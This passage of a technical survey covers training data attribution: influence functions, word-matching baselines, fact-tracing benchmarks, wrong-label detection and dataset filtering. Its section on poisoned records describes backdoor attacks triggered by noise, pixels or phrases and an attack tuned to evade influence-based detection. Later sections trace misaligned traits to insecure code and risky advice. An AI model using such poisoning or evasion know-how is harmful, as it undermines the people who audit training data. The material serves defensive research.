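| A, D, E | 2.0 | −0.27 | −0.18 | 1.00 |
| A, C, F | 3.5 | 0.27 | 3.18 | 2.43 |
| C, D, E | 5.0 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation over all 20 subsets | | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

The influence estimates rank the refits almost perfectly. The contribution ratios give the subsets {A, D, E} and {C, D, E} the same total, although one produces the lowest prediction and the other the highest.

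The correlations that Quirke and colleagues measured on GPT-2 come from a test of this kind. The test is useful for predicting the effect of changing the data. It is less informative for someone who wants to read the ten highest-scoring records, because it depends on the scores of all the records, and a method can get most of those roughly right while getting its top ten wrong. It also requires training many models, which is rarely possible when the models are large.

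### Filtering out a pattern

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test of the second kind for small language models. They chose a pattern, removed the training sentences that contained it, and trained a second model on the rest. They looked for queries that the full model got right and the second model got wrong. This difference suggests that the removed sentences had taught the full model the answer. For each of these queries, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the pattern.

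The study covers four grammatical patterns and a set of facts that link two names, such as a capital and its country. For grammar, a model gets a query right if it gives the correct sentence in a pair a higher probability than the incorrect one. For facts, it has to rank the right answer first in three differently worded sentences. The table gives the results for models trained on about five billion tokens.

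| Pattern | Correct and incorrect example | Queries only the full model got right | Queries only the second model got right | Best precision in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 69 | 1 | 86% |
| Words like "anymore", which usually need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 33 | 1 | 51% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 191 | 49 | 50% |
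| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 354 | 103 | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed texts | | 52 | 30 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | | 261 | 158 | 26% |

K-FAC had the highest precision for all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar for facts. Plain gradient similarity was usually the weakest.

The fourth column shows how far to trust the confirmation step. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model once, with the data in a different random order, so some answers would change even without filtering. For "there" and "anymore", almost all the changes went in the expected direction. For the Wikipedia facts, the second model lost 261 and gained 158. Filtering can explain some of the gains, because removing sentences about Warsaw also makes the model less likely to answer "Warsaw" when asked about other capitals. But if many of the gains are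 due to chance, many of the losses probably are too, and in those cases the removed sentences were not the reason for the original answers.

The ranking method also improved some of the results. Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each training sentence's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one, which cancels much of what the two have in common. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well for "there", word order and facts, but much worse for reflexives and "anymore". An ordinary model output often has no matching incorrect sentence, so the table's results for these two patterns are better than an investigator would often get.

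The filters made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for word order in questions found only 62% of the sentences that had the pattern, and only 62% of the sentences it selected had it. Some of the apparent errors and successes in the rankings are therefore due to the filters' mistakes.

### Word matching as a baseline

The obvious rival to all these methods is a search for shared words, which does not use the model at all. Most studies use BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s. For a query $q$ and a document $d$, its score is

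$$\sum_{w\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f_{w,d}\,(k_1+1)}{f_{w,d}+k_1\big(1-b+b\,|d|/L\big)}.$$

Here $f_{w,d}$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length, $L$ is the average length, and IDF is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ limit the effect of repetition and of document length. With the common values $k_1 = 1.5$ and $b = 0.75$, ten occurrences in a document of average length count only 2.2 times as much as one.

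BM25 had a precision of 100% for reflexive pronouns, the grammatical pattern on which the influence methods did worst, but the test nearly guaranteed this result. The example sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so subtracting one BM25 score from the other ranks training sentences with "himself" first. The filter that determined the correct answers looked for the same pronouns, so BM25 applied almost the same rule. The result does show that finding sentences with a particular word doesn't require gradients.

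BM25 matched the best influence method for word order in questions but did worse for the other patterns. For facts, the comparison was unfair to BM25. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so after the subtraction BM25 searches for any sentence about France. It improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* also found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a fact.

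Influence methods rely on particular words more than one might expect. When K-FAC selected sentences with the right pattern, they usually shared a specific word with the query. For reflexives, 96% of these sentences had the same pronoun as the query, and for "there", 88% had the same quantifier.

### The records in the other places

Most of the grammar sentences that counted as misses were still related to the query. For "the boy hurt himself", a related sentence would be "the boy hurt his knee", which has a non-reflexive pronoun that refers back to the subject. For "anymore", many sentences had a negation but no word like "anymore", or a word like it but no negation. A model could plausibly learn part of each pattern from these related sentences.

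For the Wikipedia facts, 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both names, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned only one. Other sentences expressed the relation without the right names, such as by giving the capital of Germany. These records are not necessarily mistakes, because a model that has often read about Paris may pick it as a capital without learning the fact from any one sentence.

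Some of the records counted as misses should arguably have counted as hits. To remove a fact from the training data, Sindlinger and colleagues also deleted sentences that contained only one of the two names, provided that name was not too common. But when they scored the rankings, they counted a sentence as a hit only if it contained both names. Some of the misses were therefore among the records whose removal had made the second model fail.

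Less encouragingly, 22% of the top-ten records were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They probably ranked so high because scaling every gradient to the same length gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

### Tracing invented facts

With real text, nobody can be sure where a model learned something. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented facts. Earlier benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether BM25 or gradient methods were better at finding the source of a fact, and they differed in too many ways for anyone to tell why. The paper's Controlled Attribution Benchmark, CATT, changes one property of the data at a time.

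In the first task, a language model with four billion parameters learns new functions, each of which always returns the same value. For example, a function written here as f7 might return v7 for every number. The actual names are new tokens that the model can't have seen before. Another language model writes the training documents in seven styles, from tutorials to test code. None of these documents contains the query, "The output of f7(42) is". In the second task, the model learns sorting rules, such as sending suitcases with a red strap to a queue called Birch, and the query describes a "valise" instead of a suitcase.

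If $N$ documents teach a fact, recall is the fraction of them that appear among the $N$ highest-scoring documents. Picking documents at random gives a recall of about 0.02. On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods had low recall throughout.

Two details of the experiment limit how far TRAK's collapse generalizes. TRAK used 4,000 numbers per compressed gradient, and with about 127,000 its recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51. Yu and colleagues also kept the number of training steps almost constant, so the model trained on each document 200 times when there was one document per fact, but only four times when there were 50. The decline could therefore come from having more documents per fact or from training on each one fewer times.

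They then added one distractor for each document, such as "The output of g7(35) is v7". Each distractor copies the wording of the query and ends in the same answer but concerns a different function. TRAK's recall dropped to zero, and EK-FAC's average fell from 0.59 to 0.06.

The high-scoring distractors are less clearly errors. They do not state what f7 returns, but the model learns from them to write v7 after a sentence of exactly this form, so removing them might well lower the probability of the answer. Yu and colleagues report no retraining test of this, so their result shows only that the methods fail to find the documents that state the fact, not that they fail to find influential documents.

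### Confident tokens and long documents

A document's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients. Only a few tokens state the fact, so the other tokens' gradients can outweigh theirs. Yu and colleagues call this *dilution*.

The loss makes it worse. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the usual loss is $-\log p$. An alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$. Their derivatives with respect to $p$ are $-1/p$ and $-1/[p(1-p)]$, so

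$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

When the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the token's usual gradient is a hundredth of its log-odds gradient. After training, the tokens that state a fact are often those the model predicts most confidently, so they contribute almost nothing to the score.

The first fix is to compute the gradients with the log-odds loss, and the second is to average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With the usual loss, the highest-scoring tokens in one sorting document were the names of items, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With the log-odds loss, the highest-scoring tokens were the words that gave the answer, and the document ranked 12th.

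Across all the tasks, the two fixes together raised recall by 35 percentage points for TrackStar, by 72 for plain gradient dot products, and by amounts in between for four other methods. The comparison excludes TRAK because its standard version does not score individual tokens. The table shows average recall before and after the fixes.

| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
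|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| LoGra | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.74 | 0.06 → 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| BM25 (no fixes apply) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Dilution explains less of this than the name suggests. On the function task without distractors, changing the loss alone raised the dot product's recall from 0.07 to 0.99, while selecting the top tokens alone raised it only to 0.12. With distractors, much of the problem was document length. A distractor has about 12 tokens and an ordinary document about 250, so averaging the token scores favours distractors. With the log-odds loss, summing the scores gave a recall of 0.85, compared with 0.05 for averaging them.

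BM25 still did best on the sorting rules and needed no fixes, because each rule has its own vocabulary. A benchmark where the right documents share distinctive words with the query can show that gradient methods miss documents that are easy to find by matching words, but it can't measure what those methods would add when the wording doesn't identify the right documents.

The factor $1-p$ is also informative, because it is the token's residual, the difference between a label of 1 and the predicted probability. As in linear regression, a small residual means little influence. Dropping the factor makes the score less like the effect of deleting one record and more like a contribution share. The log-odds version might therefore be worse at identifying records whose removal matters.

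### Removing the records that state a fact

Yu and colleagues tested this on FTRACE-TREX, a collection of 1.56 million training examples from Wikipedia abstracts, annotated with the facts each one states. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model and chose 50 facts it had learned. The annotations list 11,522 examples that state these facts. Each method selected the same number of examples. For each method, Yu and colleagues removed the examples it selected and fine-tuned the original model again. Models fine-tuned without any removal correctly answered an average of 86% of the 50 questions about these facts.

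| Examples removed | Share of the annotated examples among them | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (percentage points) | Fall on other facts with the same relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples annotated as stating the facts | 100% | 9 | 1 |
| Chosen by BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| Chosen by TRAK, standard | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| Chosen by TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC, standard | 17% | 30 | 11 |
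| Chosen by EK-FAC, both fixes | 28% | 46 | 14 |

Removing every example that stated the facts barely hurt the model. EK-FAC with both fixes found only 28% of those examples, but removing the examples it selected hurt the model five times as much. BM25 would easily win a test of whether the top records state the fact, but its selection was a much worse guide than EK-FAC's to what the model's answers depend on.

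Removing the examples EK-FAC selected also made the model worse at similar facts about other people and places (last column), apparently because it had learned from some of those examples what kind of answer a question needs. This drop is much smaller than the drop on the 50 facts themselves, so it does not explain most of the difference.

The results on Wikipedia facts from Sindlinger and colleagues are consistent with this. Their full model gave the right answer for 659 of the facts they examined, and the second model gave the right answer for 398 of those, even though the filter had removed the sentences that mentioned both names. Some sentences probably escaped the filter by using other forms of a name, and the model may have guessed some answers. Still, a sentence can state a fact plainly without being the reason the model answers correctly.

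The log-odds loss probably succeeds because this test removes thousands of examples together. Ordinary influence gives low scores to examples that only repeat what others support, like employee F in the bonus table, but deleting all of them can still change the answer. A score that ignores the residual can therefore be worse than ordinary influence for single deletions but better for large groups.

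### Training on the top records once more

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used a third kind of test that does not require retraining from scratch. They trained the finished model for one more step on the highest-scoring records and measured how much the probability of the query changed, in either direction.

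On a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, a training step on BM25's top record changed the probability by 159%. TrackStar was hardly better than chance by this test. Its top record changed the probability by 4%, compared with 2% for a random record. With ten records, the change was 57% for BM25 and 9% for both TrackStar and random selection.

However, the step uses the records' full gradients, while TrackStar scales them all to the same length. TrackStar can therefore give high scores to records whose gradients point in the right direction but have little effect in a single step. This worsens its results on this test but might not on others.

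BM25's success is also consistent with its poor result when Yu and colleagues removed the records it selected, because the two tests measure different things. Training the finished model again on a passage that shares the query's words can easily raise or lower the query's probability. Removing that passage may still change nothing if the model can learn the same thing from other records.

Unlike most methods, Berdoz and colleagues' own method, DABGO, starts from the query. It trains one copy of the model towards the query and another away from it, then ranks training records by how much their losses differ between the two copies. It beat BM25 at most settings on Wikipedia and at every setting on a collection of literary texts. Berdoz and colleagues also removed each method's top 20, 50 or 100 records and retrained from scratch. Removing DABGO's selections raised the query's loss most. Retraining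 is in principle a more convincing check than the single step, but they tested only four queries this way.

### Do different methods choose the same records?

If several methods gave high scores to the same records, that would be some reassurance, even without knowing which records are right. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The methods belong to four families, which compare records by gradients, the model's internal states, vectors from a separate text-embedding model, or shared words. The models learned five tasks, including mathematics, programming and answering questions about a text.

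Rankings from different families of methods agreed poorly, and the model made little difference. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random records another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time, and between families, only pairs of one word-matching and one embedding method exceeded 65%.

Reading the records suggested why. BM25 often matched repeated phrases from instruction templates. The gradient, internal-state and embedding methods tended to group records by the kind of response they required. Some of their lists put refusals of unsafe requests next to statements about when a model's knowledge ends, although their topics are unrelated.

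Even within the gradient family, methods with and without the Hessian had negligible rank correlation, yet one could predict fairly well which of two records the other would choose. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that such methods agree on the relative importance of individual records but not on the whole ranking. This can't be quite right, because if two rankings agree on 75% of random pairs, Kendall's τ, a standard measure of rank correlation, is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, which is far from negligible.

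The explanation is probably that they fitted a separate formula for each query, and its coefficient could be negative. The formula could therefore predict one ranking accurately from the other even if the two were roughly reversed. If the rankings agreed for some queries and were reversed for others, the predictions would be good but the average correlation would be near zero. A faster method would then be a poor replacement for a Hessian-based one, because for some queries its top records would be near the bottom of the Hessian-based ranking.

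Low agreement between methods does not show that any of them is wrong, because a search for passages that state a fact and a search for the records on which an answer depends should return different lists. However, low agreement adds to the doubts about using a word search to preselect records for an influence method.

### Tests of contribution ratios

None of these studies tested contribution ratios, and Rass and Dallinger tested only whether their software finds the right rules. For label weights, Geertsema and Lu ran a more relevant test. They retrained boosted trees without the records that AXIL ranked highest.

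Recovering records with a known pattern would be a poor test of the ratio. The ratio is zero for every record that does not meet the rule's condition, so if at least ten records meet the condition, all ten on the list will have the pattern, at least weakly. A precision of 100% would be as uninformative as it was for BM25 and reflexive pronouns.

Retraining would be more informative. In the bonus table, the ratios had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with the predictions of the refitted models, but the table has just six made-up employees, so we can't tell from it how the ratios would do on real data. One could test them directly by removing the ten records listed for a rule, refitting the regression, and comparing the change in the rule's coefficient with the change after removing ten random records that also meet the rule's condition. This would take only a few extra fits per rule, and would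 show whether the list contains the records that made the rule significant.

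## Choosing which records to inspect

A person can read a few hundred records of a dataset that may contain thousands or millions. The procedure for choosing them is the same for a salary table and a language model:

1. Choose the target, which can be a rule, one prediction or a group of errors.
2. Score every record with a method that suits the target.
3. Sort the records by score.
4. Read the top of the list alongside a random sample of other records.
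5. Decide whether to keep, correct or delete each record.
6. Refit the model and check whether its behaviour has changed.

The random sample shows how common the problem is in general. If half of the top records contain typing errors and so do half of the random ones, the ranking is no better than random selection for locating those errors. Shuffling the two groups together and hiding the scores helps, because a reader who expects a fault is more likely to see one. For a rule about women's pay, the random sample should also consist of women, because otherwise the main difference between the groups will be the share of women in each.

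The refit also needs to be compared with a second refit that leaves out the same number of randomly chosen records. For neural networks, this comparison requires several refits of each kind.

Which score to use depends on the purpose. Firing strengths and contribution ratios pick out records that show a pattern, so Rass and Dallinger's lists of ten records can help someone understand what a rule covers. Self-influence is better for finding wrong labels because it is high when a label is hard for the model to fit. Finding which records moved the model towards a particular output requires measuring their influence on that query.

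Koh and Liang give a good example of the last kind. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the 21 children who had not, and the model trained on the remaining records misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was hard to find from the coefficients, since 14 of the 127 inputs had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But when they computed influence for one misclassified child, each of the four remaining training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential record.

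All four records were correct, and deleting them unread would have left the model with no records of children. Someone who read them could notice that the table had almost no children and look for more.

### An inspection budget

Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are bad and a reviewer has time to read 200. Reading 200 at random finds about two bad records. If 30% of the top 200 records on a ranked list are bad, reading those finds 60.

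The 30% precision is only an example. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests on known patterns and facts, the best method's precision in the top ten ranged from 26% to 86%. Precision also tends to fall further down a list, so it makes sense to read in batches. If the first 100 records contain 45 bad ones and the next 100 contain 15, the third batch will probably contain fewer still. The ranking no longer helps once a batch has hardly more bad records than the random sample.

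The list in this example misses 40 bad records among the other 9,800. You would have to read about 730 of the 9,800 at random for a 95% chance of finding even one bad record. A small random sample therefore can't show that the rest of the data is clean. If 50 random records from the rest contain no bad ones, the 95% upper confidence limit is still more than 500 bad records.

### Wrong labels and the plain-loss baseline

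The simplest way to look for wrong labels is to sort the records by the model's loss on them, which requires no gradients or Hessian. Self-influence is closely related to the loss. For a line fitted by least squares, it equals twice the leverage times the loss. The table gives the loss and self-influence for the five employees from the salary example.

| Record | Loss | Leverage | Estimated self-influence | Actual rise in the record's loss after deletion |
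|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| C | 4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| D | 49 | 0.3 | 29.4 | 51 |
| E | 16 | 0.6 | 19.2 | 84 |

If all records had the same leverage, loss and self-influence would rank them the same way. An experiment in which self-influence finds many wrong labels is therefore weak evidence for the value of influence functions unless it also reports how many are found by loss alone. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) prefers self-influence to loss for its better theoretical grounding. That is a reason to test self-influence, but the comparison with loss is still necessary.

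Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 emails in a spam dataset, trained a logistic regression, and simulated a person who reads the emails in a given order and corrects any flipped labels. Over 40 repetitions, ranking by self-influence found the flipped labels faster than ranking by loss or reading at random.

Both scores can miss wrong labels that a neural network has memorised. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier on 50,000 small photos after changing 10% of the labels to the most plausible wrong class. The trained network reproduced 99.6% of the training labels, so it had memorised nearly all of the wrong ones, and its final loss on them was probably very small. TracIn also uses checkpoints from earlier in training, when the network still got more of these images wrong. The first 20% of its ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, so over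 40% of the images in that portion were mislabelled. Influence functions and representer points, which use only the final model, found less than half of the wrong labels in the same number of images. The experiment did not include a ranking by loss at the same checkpoints, so it doesn't separate the effect of TracIn's gradients from that of the earlier checkpoints.

Later tests found smaller gaps between methods. *f-INE* (2025) reports that, on handwritten digits with 20% of the labels wrong, its own method and TracIn did about equally well, ahead of influence functions by about 4% and of TRAK by about 14%. The methods were also close together in *Integrated Influence*'s test.

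*Confident learning* also gets around memorisation, by predicting each label with a model that did not train on it. According to *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025), the method splits the data into parts, trains models on different parts, and uses their predicted probabilities to estimate how often each true class has received each label. The salary line shows why it helps to leave out the record being predicted. The fitted line misses D's salary by 7 and E's by 4, but it misses each by 10 when fitted without that record.

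The benchmark *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (November 2026) scored 5,000 training examples in each of 22 settings. Its own "label-swap" score, which needs only the final model, had a higher AUC than every other final-model score in all 22 settings. TracIn did about as well, but it needs checkpoints from the training run.

The benchmark also compared models retrained after suspect examples were removed, in 11 settings with wrong labels. In 10 of them, removing the examples flagged by the benchmark's own method gave better models than removing the same number with the highest loss. Confident learning did about as well as the benchmark's method but required four extra training runs. Removing the highest-loss examples still improved the model in every setting, so loss is a strong baseline and a reasonable starting point for someone with only a final model and little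 computing time.

If trusted labels are available for a set of test cases, the target can instead be a group of errors. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) added up each training image's influence on all the misclassified test images. For both handwritten digits and chest X-rays, images with flipped labels tended to have positive scores, meaning they contributed to the errors. Most other images had negative scores.

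### Shortcuts in the training data

A model can learn a shortcut from its training data even when every label is correct. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) looked for one in a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on 10,000 sentence pairs. Other researchers had suggested that such models simply answer "yes" when the two sentences share most of their words.

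For one test pair, the model correctly answered that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". But the training pairs that most supported this answer did not switch between active and passive voice. One was "Because you're having fun" paired with itself, and another was "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". In these pairs, as in the test pair, the two halves shared many words.

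To measure this, Han and colleagues fitted a curve to the training pairs' word overlap $o$ as a function of their influence $s$:

$$o \approx a s^2 + b s + c.$$

A positive $a$ means that overlap is higher among the training pairs that most support or most oppose the prediction than among those in the middle of the ranking. For test pairs designed to have complete overlap, $a$ averaged 0.0033, whether the model answered "yes" or "no", compared with 0.00065 for ordinary test pairs. When Han and colleagues added "not" to the second sentence of some designed pairs, $a$ for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005, and training pairs containing negations became more influential.

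Han and colleagues also checked the ranking by retraining. Removing the 10% of training pairs that most supported a prediction lowered the model's confidence in it by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% hardly changed it. This supports the ranking but doesn't test whether the model uses overlap as a shortcut, because they removed the top pairs regardless of their overlap. Training pairs with high overlap might also rank highly for a high-overlap test pair simply because they resemble it. Han and colleagues therefore treat a shared feature among the top records as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model relies on it. A more direct test would be to remove the high-overlap pairs, or balance their labels, and retrain.

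### Poisoned records

In *poisoning*, an attacker inserts training records that make a model get chosen inputs wrong. Ordinary influence scores often miss these records, even though the records cause the errors.

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, also by Hammoudeh and Lowd, demonstrates this with a deliberately easy case. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 photos, plus 150 images of a handwritten zero labelled "airplane". The networks then classified every new zero as an airplane. Networks trained without the 150 images did so only about half the time, so those images were clearly responsible. None of the four standard methods consistently ranked them among the five most influential records for a new zero, and influence functions ranked frog photos highest. The networks had learned the zeros so well that the low-loss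 penalty pushed those images down the rankings.

Of the methods that scale gradients to length 1, the most successful was GAS, which uses TracIn's checkpoints but compares gradients by their cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{GAS}(z, z') = \sum_t \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\cos\!\big(\nabla\ell(w_t, z),\,\nabla\ell(w_t, z')\big).$$

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested it on four published attacks. They worked on one attacked input at a time, repeatedly removing the training records with unusually high scores and retraining the model until it no longer made the attacker's chosen error.

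| Attack | Success before removal | Poisoned records removed | Clean records removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, triggered by a burst of noise | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Images, triggered by changed pixels | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Text, aimed at a chosen phrase | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Images, aimed at a single photo | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

For the text attack, the procedure removes nearly all of the 50 poisoned records and only about 13 of some 67,000 clean ones. It doesn't stop until the attack fails on the chosen input, so that failure is guaranteed. The speech attack result is more informative because the procedure used only one target, yet the attack's success rate across all targets fell from 100% to 4.7%.

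Someone defending a model usually doesn't know which input the attacker chose. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore compute the scores for many inputs and look for one with an unusual cluster of very high scores. This worked almost perfectly for three of the attacks and fairly well for the fourth. They expect this method to fail if the attack uses very few records, if poisoned records make up a large part of the data, or if the attacker keeps their influence ordinary. When they modified the last attack in the table to keep its influence scores low, detection became only slightly worse.

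Inspecting records by eye would probably not catch that attack, because its poisoned photos have correct labels and look natural. In such cases the evidence has to come from refitting the model. Automatic removal is also risky, since an attacker could insert records that trigger the removal of many good ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting the number of removals and having a person investigate if the limit is exceeded.

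### Scoring records against a concept

For a language model, the unwanted behaviour is often broader than any one answer. If the query is a single malicious reply, the top records may match its wording or its incidental details. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the query with a *concept vector*. This is a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as being "evil". If $a(x)$ are the activations for a text $x$, the dot product $v\cdot a(x)$ measures how strongly the trait is present. The score of training record $z$ is then

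$$\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z).$$

This is the usual influence formula with the gradient of the trait in place of the gradient of an output.

In one example, a model recommended violence as revenge and also mentioned identity verification and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced this response to training records about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence traced it to records about crime, slavery and conspiracy theories.

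Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four datasets in which half of the records contained harmful material, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They fine-tuned models with seven and eight billion parameters, removed the highest-scoring records and fine-tuned again. Another language model rated how "evil" the answers were. On every dataset, removing records chosen by Concept Influence reduced the trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top-ranked records strengthened the trait. With the insecure code, the rating was about 1 out of 100 after training on all the data and roughly ten times as high after training on the top-ranked records.

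The method takes as long as ordinary influence functions, about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 records. Ignoring the Hessian and making some further approximations reduces the score to the dot product of $v$ with the training record's own activations, which took 57 seconds. This shortcut worked well when the harmful records resembled the behaviour under test, but sometimes failed completely when they did not, as with wrong solutions to maths problems. Much like a firing strength, it only measures whether the record itself shows the trait and no longer estimates what training on the record does.

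The shortcut did best on a real collection of conversations with an assistant. Training on all of it raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of records that the shortcut ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score but an "evil" rating of 0.8. The "evil" ratings are out of 100, so the model was never very harmful.

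All of these scores depend on the concept vector. If it measures rudeness instead of malice, the ranking will be wrong and you can't tell from the scores, so it is worth checking the vector on texts that clearly do or don't express the concept.

### When removing the top records changes nothing

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried the whole procedure on behaviours that a model learned during ordinary fine-tuning. They trained an intermediate version of OLMo 3, an open language model, on 25,000 documents, then looked for the records behind seven behaviours, including heavy use of bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the top 10% or 25% of the documents and trained again.

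For most behaviours, no method did better than removing documents at random. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top-ranked 10% did not make the model produce such phrases less often. The exception was refusing harmful requests, which the model did less often after the removal.

The likely reason is that the model had already learned most of these behaviours in earlier training. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned it only on programming problems, it still showed most of them, although some were weaker and refusals did not increase. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model act as an assistant in general, which included the other behaviours. If so, the records from which it learned them were not in the dataset that Rosser and Lee scored. They used a small sample of the data and trained only matrices added to the model, so full-scale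 training might give different results.

The same methods did work on a simpler test. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 harmless conversations with 6,000 records of risky financial advice. Training on the risky advice makes a model give harmful answers on other topics too. Each method removed 6,000 of the 12,000 records.

| How they chose the records | Risky records among the 6,000 removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
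|---|---|---|
| No removal | | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in the model's activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on the activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading every record | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC removed more risky records than the method based on changes in activations, but the model then gave twice as many harmful answers as it did after the other method's removals. As in Yu and colleagues' removal test, the number of right records on a list did not predict the effect of removing them.

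The last row matters for the inspection budget because a language model can read the whole dataset if bad records are recognisable from their text, and there may then be no need to rank the records first. Influence is more useful when nobody knows what a bad record looks like.

### Deleting, upweighting or rewriting

The result also depends on what is done to the selected records. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, applied three changes to the same selected records. They studied *abstention*, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to select, from 64,000 fine-tuning examples, the 1,600 that most encouraged abstention and the 1,600 that most discouraged it. They then deleted a group, doubled its weight or rewrote its responses, and retrained the model from the same starting point with the data in the same order. For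 comparison, they made the same changes to 1,600 random examples.

Deleting examples and doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, although influence functions are supposed to predict what these changes do. Neither reliably worked better than the same change to random examples, and some effects went in the wrong direction. Selecting 3,200 examples instead of 1,600 did not help.

Rewriting worked much better. Luo and colleagues kept each question and replaced the response with one of 80 refusals. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model then declined to answer.

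| Model | No change | 1,600 random examples rewritten | 1,600 that encouraged abstention rewritten | 1,600 that discouraged it rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 billion parameters | 35 | 39 | 43 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 48 | 48 | 56 | 63 |
| Gemma3, 4 billion | 42 | 47 | 63 | 49 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 47 | 50 | 60 | 63 |

Rewriting adds 1,600 examples of abstention, which should have some effect wherever the examples come from. The second column of results shows that this effect accounts for only a small part of the change. On the smallest model, examples selected by influence also worked better than those selected by TRAK, plain loss or several other scores.

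One of the selected examples suggests why. A user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?", and the original response offers a vague comparison instead of saying it doesn't know. If the example is deleted, the model still learns from many others to answer such questions, whereas rewriting it gives the model a contrary example. Correcting a label and deleting the record also had different effects in the bonus table.

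Rewriting also made the models decline more questions that they should have answered. In a second experiment on refusing harmful requests, rewriting the examples that encouraged refusal made the model safer on most benchmarks for harmful prompts, but its score on a test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

The study supports correcting a record rather than deleting it when the right answer is known. It doesn't show that the selected examples were bad. Rewriting examples that already encouraged abstention also had a large effect, so a record can score high simply because the model is sensitive to what that record teaches.

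### Wrongly blamed records

In the budget example, deleting the top 200 records without reading them would remove 60 bad records and 140 good ones. Losing those 140 of the 9,900 good records could do more harm than losing 140 at random, because they are unusual for the model and some may be its only examples of a rare case, like the four children in the hospital data.

Self-influence tends to be higher for records from small groups. Suppose a salary table has 3 women and 297 men, and the model predicts salary from gender alone. Each woman has a leverage of 1/3 and each man 1/297. If the model's error is the same for a woman and a man, the woman's estimated self-influence is 99 times the man's. Deleting the records with the highest self-influence would therefore tend to remove women whose salaries are recorded correctly, leaving the model with even less data about women.
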